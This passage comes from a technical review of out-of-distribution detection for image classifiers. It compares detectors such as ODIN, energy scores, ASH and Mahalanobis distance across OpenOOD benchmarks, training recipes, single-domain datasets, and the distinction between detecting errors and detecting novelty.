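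The pixel step may also make detection worse. Without it, ODIN at a high temperature should rank images much as the energy score does, yet the energy score is nearly five points ahead on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a 2026 study that follows OpenOOD's tuning protocol, tested ODIN with four temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and step sizes of 0.0014 and 0.0028. Neither step size is zero, so if version 1.5 used the same settings, tuning could not turn the step off even where it made detection worse.

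The tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, so tuning could favour far-OOD results there. This cannot explain the CIFAR results, because those tuning images come from TinyImageNet, a near-OOD set, and ODIN still lost on near-OOD images.

Another explanation is that some classes look alike. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and a network may divide its probability among several of them. This lowers the softmax score but hardly changes the average margin, which ODIN relies on at a high temperature. The made-up logits below are for a network with 1,000 classes, and every logit not listed is zero.

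| Image | Largest logits | Softmax score | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known breed, easily confused with another | 12, 12 | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| Known breed, easy to recognise | 10 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| Unknown breed resembling two known ones | 11, 11 | 0.50 | 11.0 |
| Striped texture | 8 | 0.75 | 8.0 |

The softmax score wrongly ranks the texture as more familiar than the easily confused dog, and the margin corrects this. But the margin wrongly ranks the unknown breed as more familiar than the easily recognised one, a pair that the softmax score orders correctly. Ignoring confusion between similar classes therefore improves detection of far-OOD images but worsens detection of near-OOD ones. The energy score shows a milder version of this pattern on ImageNet-1K, where it improves on the baseline by 4.2 points for far-OOD images but does not improve on it for near-OOD ones.

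### Different winners on different data

None of the roughly 40 methods in version 1.5 is best on all the benchmarks. ASH, a detector that deletes most of an image's feature values before computing the logits, has the highest AUROC of the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, at 78.2% for near-OOD images and 95.7% for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 its scores are 75.3% and 78.5%, well below the softmax baseline. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space has the highest near-OOD score of the post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, but its near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K is 71.1%, compared with 76.0% for the baseline.

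GradNorm's strong results on ImageNet do not hold on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues had found it far better than the softmax score on ImageNet, and its far-OOD AUROC there is 90.3% in version 1.5. With CIFAR-10, its AUROC drops to 57.6% on far-OOD images and 54.9% on near-OOD images, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The baseline is hardest to beat on near-OOD images. Of the 19 other post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet-200, only one had a higher near-OOD AUROC, by 0.4 points. On far-OOD images, ten of the 19 beat the baseline, including ODIN. The one detector that beat it on near-OOD images was the softmax score with a moderate temperature, of the kind that Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration. It also beat the baseline in the other seven comparisons, by up to 2.3 points. A moderate temperature therefore gives a small but consistent improvement on this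 benchmark, while the full ODIN procedure does not.

Methods that change the training also have difficulty with larger datasets. LogitNorm, which keeps the logits from growing during training, raises the softmax score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 92.3% for near-OOD images and from 90.7% to 96.7% for far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, it improves far-OOD detection but lowers near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 74.6%. *Generalized ODIN*'s method reaches 95.5% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it scores 70.8% on near-OOD images and 85.5% on far-OOD images, both lower than the original ODIN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training on ImageNet.

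A single average can hide these differences. Park and colleagues average over unfamiliar sets, and each CIFAR benchmark has two near-OOD sets and four far-OOD sets. On ImageNet-1K, their average is higher for ODIN (83.6%) than for the baseline (81.6%), although ODIN does worse than the baseline on the near-OOD sets. Averaged over all four familiar sets, AUROC is 84.1% for ODIN and 84.4% for the baseline.

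Park and colleagues also made new measurements on four other types of ImageNet network. The softmax baseline's average AUROC ranged from 79.8% on a DenseNet to 88.1% on a RegNet, a wider range than most gaps between detectors on a single network. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. Its average AUROC varied even more, from 65.9% to 88.3%.

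### The influence of the training recipe

Training can also make two networks of the same type differ. *One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates this effect by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. Their training recipes differ in, for example, how the images were distorted, whether adversarial examples were used and how long training lasted. None of the recipes was designed for detection. The study ran 21 detectors on each network with eight sets of unfamiliar images: the five that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, two of simple black-and-white pictures (digits and clothing), and one of artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

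More accurate networks are not necessarily better at detection. Up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in this range had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which lowers accuracy. Above 76%, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08), but some training recipes greatly worsened detection. The TorchVision 2 recipe reached the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but its AUROC averaged only 74.3% over all detectors and unfamiliar sets. AugMix, which trains on blends of several distorted versions of each picture, reached 77.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 89.7%.

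TorchVision 2 combines several techniques, including MixUp and CutMix. MixUp trains the network on a blend of two pictures and splits the label between their classes. CutMix also splits the label, but it pastes a patch of one picture into the other instead of blending them. The table shows FPR95 against iNaturalist for two detectors: one that uses the largest logit as its score, and ReAct, which caps unusually high feature values before computing an energy score.

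| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct goes from being the much better detector to the worse one. The study measured the features to explain this, and found that they vary less under the newer recipes and that the largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. ReAct relies on a pattern of feature values that is present after standard training but not after training with TorchVision 2.

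MixUp may change the logits because of how its labels affect the loss. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. If a MixUp image is labeled 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match those shares, so the dog logit should exceed the cat logit by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A larger gap raises the loss. This probably doesn't fully explain the poor detection, because LogitNorm also stops larger logits from lowering the loss, yet it improves detection on CIFAR-10.

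The researchers then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the network for 10% and the detector for 7%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, so a detector's performance depended more on whether it suited the network than on its average quality. When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, on which every detector performed poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

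SCALE, a successor to ASH that rescales feature values, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely between recipes. GRAM, which compares correlations between feature values in many layers with those of the training images, ranked 6.5 on average and was steadier. In version 1.5 of OpenOOD, GRAM had been one of the weakest detectors, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7% on ImageNet-1K. The 2026 study used a different implementation, which follows the original method more closely and draws on earlier layers. The test images also differed, but the contrast suggests that a poor benchmark result may reflect the implementation rather than the method.

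These results all come from one type of network, but a smaller test of four vision transformers, a newer design, also found higher accuracy without better detection. Zhang and colleagues had already found in version 1.5 that two transformers were about five points more accurate than ResNet-50 but not clearly better at detection. They suspect that researchers have adapted most detectors to older designs. Networks trained on much broader data look more promising. In their tests, a simple classifier added to DINOv2, a network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than an ImageNet-trained network of the same size.

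### Classifiers for a single kind of image

CIFAR and ImageNet cover many kinds of things, but many classifiers are used on only one kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite pictures. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on eight such collections, which also included food, rocks, clothing, yoga poses and waste. In each, they left out some classes, usually about a third, and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest. One group of unfamiliar images came from the left-out classes, and the other consisted of entirely different pictures, such as digits, house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays.

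The table shows averages over the eight collections in percent. As in version 1.5, FPR95 counts unfamiliar images as positive.

| Detector | FPR95, different pictures | AUROC, different pictures | FPR95, left-out classes | AUROC, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.3 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Energy score | 52.7 | 81.7 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0 | 87.4 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
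| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6 | 91.2 | 70.1 | 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv2 features | 1.1 | 99.6 | 81.2 | 62.3 |

A tissue classifier using the softmax baseline would have to reject about half of the tissue images it should accept in order to catch nearly all the images unrelated to tissue. A person could easily tell the two apart. Distances between features detect the unrelated images much better, and detection using distances between DINOv2 features is almost perfect without any training on the collection's classes.

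The ranking changes on the left-out classes, where the softmax baseline has a slightly higher AUROC than both distance methods trained on the same classes. DINOv2 has the lowest AUROC because it was not trained to recognize which differences between tissues matter. No detector in the table is good enough to use on these images.

Yang, Kar and colleagues blame the way training shapes the features. A network trained only on tissue samples is not rewarded for learning features that distinguish tissue from a street scene, because every class is tissue. For six of the eight collections, the features varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes. The researchers prove that the softmax and energy scores can hardly separate two groups of images if their features are similar in these directions and the last layer does not use the others. The proof assumes this similarity,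 so it does not show that unfamiliar images always resemble familiar ones in these directions.

Their own results suggest that the collapse is incomplete. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network's features, does far better than the softmax score on different pictures, so the features must still contain information that is missing from the logits. In 38 of 40 experiments, unfamiliar images also had larger feature values outside the main directions than familiar images did.

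Starting from a better network did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained DINOv2 further on each collection's classes, the FPR95 of its Mahalanobis distance on different pictures rose from 1.1% to 22.3%. To address this, they trained the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features that is unrelated to the classes. This lowered the softmax baseline's FPR95 from 51.3% to 42.2% on different pictures and from 73.0% to 66.7% on left-out classes. The Mahalanobis distance improved more, with its FPR95 falling to 13.9% and 59.1%. Cross-entropy training seems to account for part of the weakness, but the method requires retraining the network, and left-out classes remain hard to detect.

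### Familiar classes in new styles

A detector that reacts to style will also reject familiar objects that merely look different. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues added such images to the familiar images in the ImageNet test and left the unfamiliar ones unchanged. Some of the added images were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, some showed the classes in different artistic styles, and the rest came from a newer collection of photographs. Zhang and colleagues call this task full-spectrum detection.

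Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. A method that groups the classes during training had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

Training on distorted pictures helped in some cases. The detector SHE compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class. With AugMix, its near-OOD AUROC rose from 61.2% to 69.7% in the full-spectrum test, but its far-OOD AUROC hardly changed.

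Whether these drops are failures depends on what the detector is for. Zhang and colleagues point out that rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. However, the network classified only 54% of the familiar images in this test correctly. If the network mistakes a drawing of a dog for a teapot, an operator would want the detector to reject the drawing, but the full-spectrum test counts that as a mistake. The softmax score loses points for such rejections because it tends to be low when the classifier is wrong.

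### Mislabelled images and new classes

Overlapping classes are a greater problem for ImageNet than for CIFAR, because it is hard to find photographs that contain none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein made NINCO for this reason. In their 2023 paper *In or Out?*, they examined the sets that researchers had been using as unfamiliar data for ImageNet and found that more than half of the images in some sets showed an ImageNet class. By the formula given earlier, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of no more than about 75% on such a set. The mislabelled images also halve the measured difference between two detectors, and a detector that correctly accepts them gets a lower score.

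Checking for identical objects can miss some overlap, because classes can have different names and nearly the same meaning. Recalcati and colleagues tested a scene classifier trained on Places365, using ImageNet as the source of unfamiliar images. The classifier labelled an image from the "alp" class as "mountain" and one from "mountain tent" as "campsite". A test based on the source of each image would count both as unfamiliar images that the detector should have caught, but most users would be content with the labels. Recalcati and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet classes by how close they were in meaning to a Places365 class and treated the closest as familiar. Different ways of sorting produced different rankings of the detectors.

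Even with correct labels, most tests change the class and the style of an image at the same time. *ImageNet-OOD* tried to separate the two by using images with new classes but as little change in style as possible. The paper reports that detectors respond more strongly to a new style than to a new class, and that newer detectors improve very little on the softmax baseline when only the class is new. *Generalized ODIN*'s tests with photographs and sketches had suggested the same in 2020. Two other results are consistent with this. In version 1.5, ODIN improves on the baseline only for far-OOD images, and in tests of classifiers for a single kind of image, distance methods lose their advantage once the pictures share a style.

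### Scoring errors and novelty together

An operator may want to reject any image that the classifier gets wrong, whether its class is new or the image is familiar but hard to recognise. *One Model, Many Behaviors* provides figures for comparing detectors on both kinds of image. The table shows AUROC in percent across its 56 networks. The first column measures how well a score ranks correctly classified images above misclassified familiar ones, and the second measures how well it ranks them above unfamiliar ones. The third measures how well it ranks misclassified familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

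| Detector | Correct above misclassified | Correct above unfamiliar | Misclassified above unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The usual test of novelty combines the last two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 76% accuracy, the softmax baseline gets about 85%, nearest neighbours 88% and GRAM 90%. The baseline comes last only because it gives low scores to familiar images that the classifier mislabels.

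If the aim is to accept correct answers and reject everything else, the relevant score is instead an average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of errors and unfamiliar images among those to reject. With equal numbers of each, the softmax baseline scores 88%, nearest neighbours 76% and GRAM 70%. The baseline leads in both columns, so it would score highest with any other mixture too. The original tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel left misclassified images out of the familiar group, so they correspond to the second column, where the three detectors are nearly equal.

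In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues also compared a range of confidence scores on errors and several kinds of changed or unfamiliar images, and a plain softmax score did best overall. Ray and Srivastava cite work by Xia and Bouganis, who noticed that many detectors improve on the softmax baseline for unfamiliar images but do worse at separating correct answers from errors. Xia and Bouganis therefore added information to the softmax score instead of replacing it, which matched or improved on the baseline for a variety of networks and unfamiliar sets.

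Some applications still need a detector of novelty rather than a detector of errors. A biologist searching photographs for undescribed species wants to find unknown animals, and a score that also flags blurred photographs of sparrows creates extra work. The third column is the relevant one for this purpose, and the softmax baseline is 22 points behind GRAM there.
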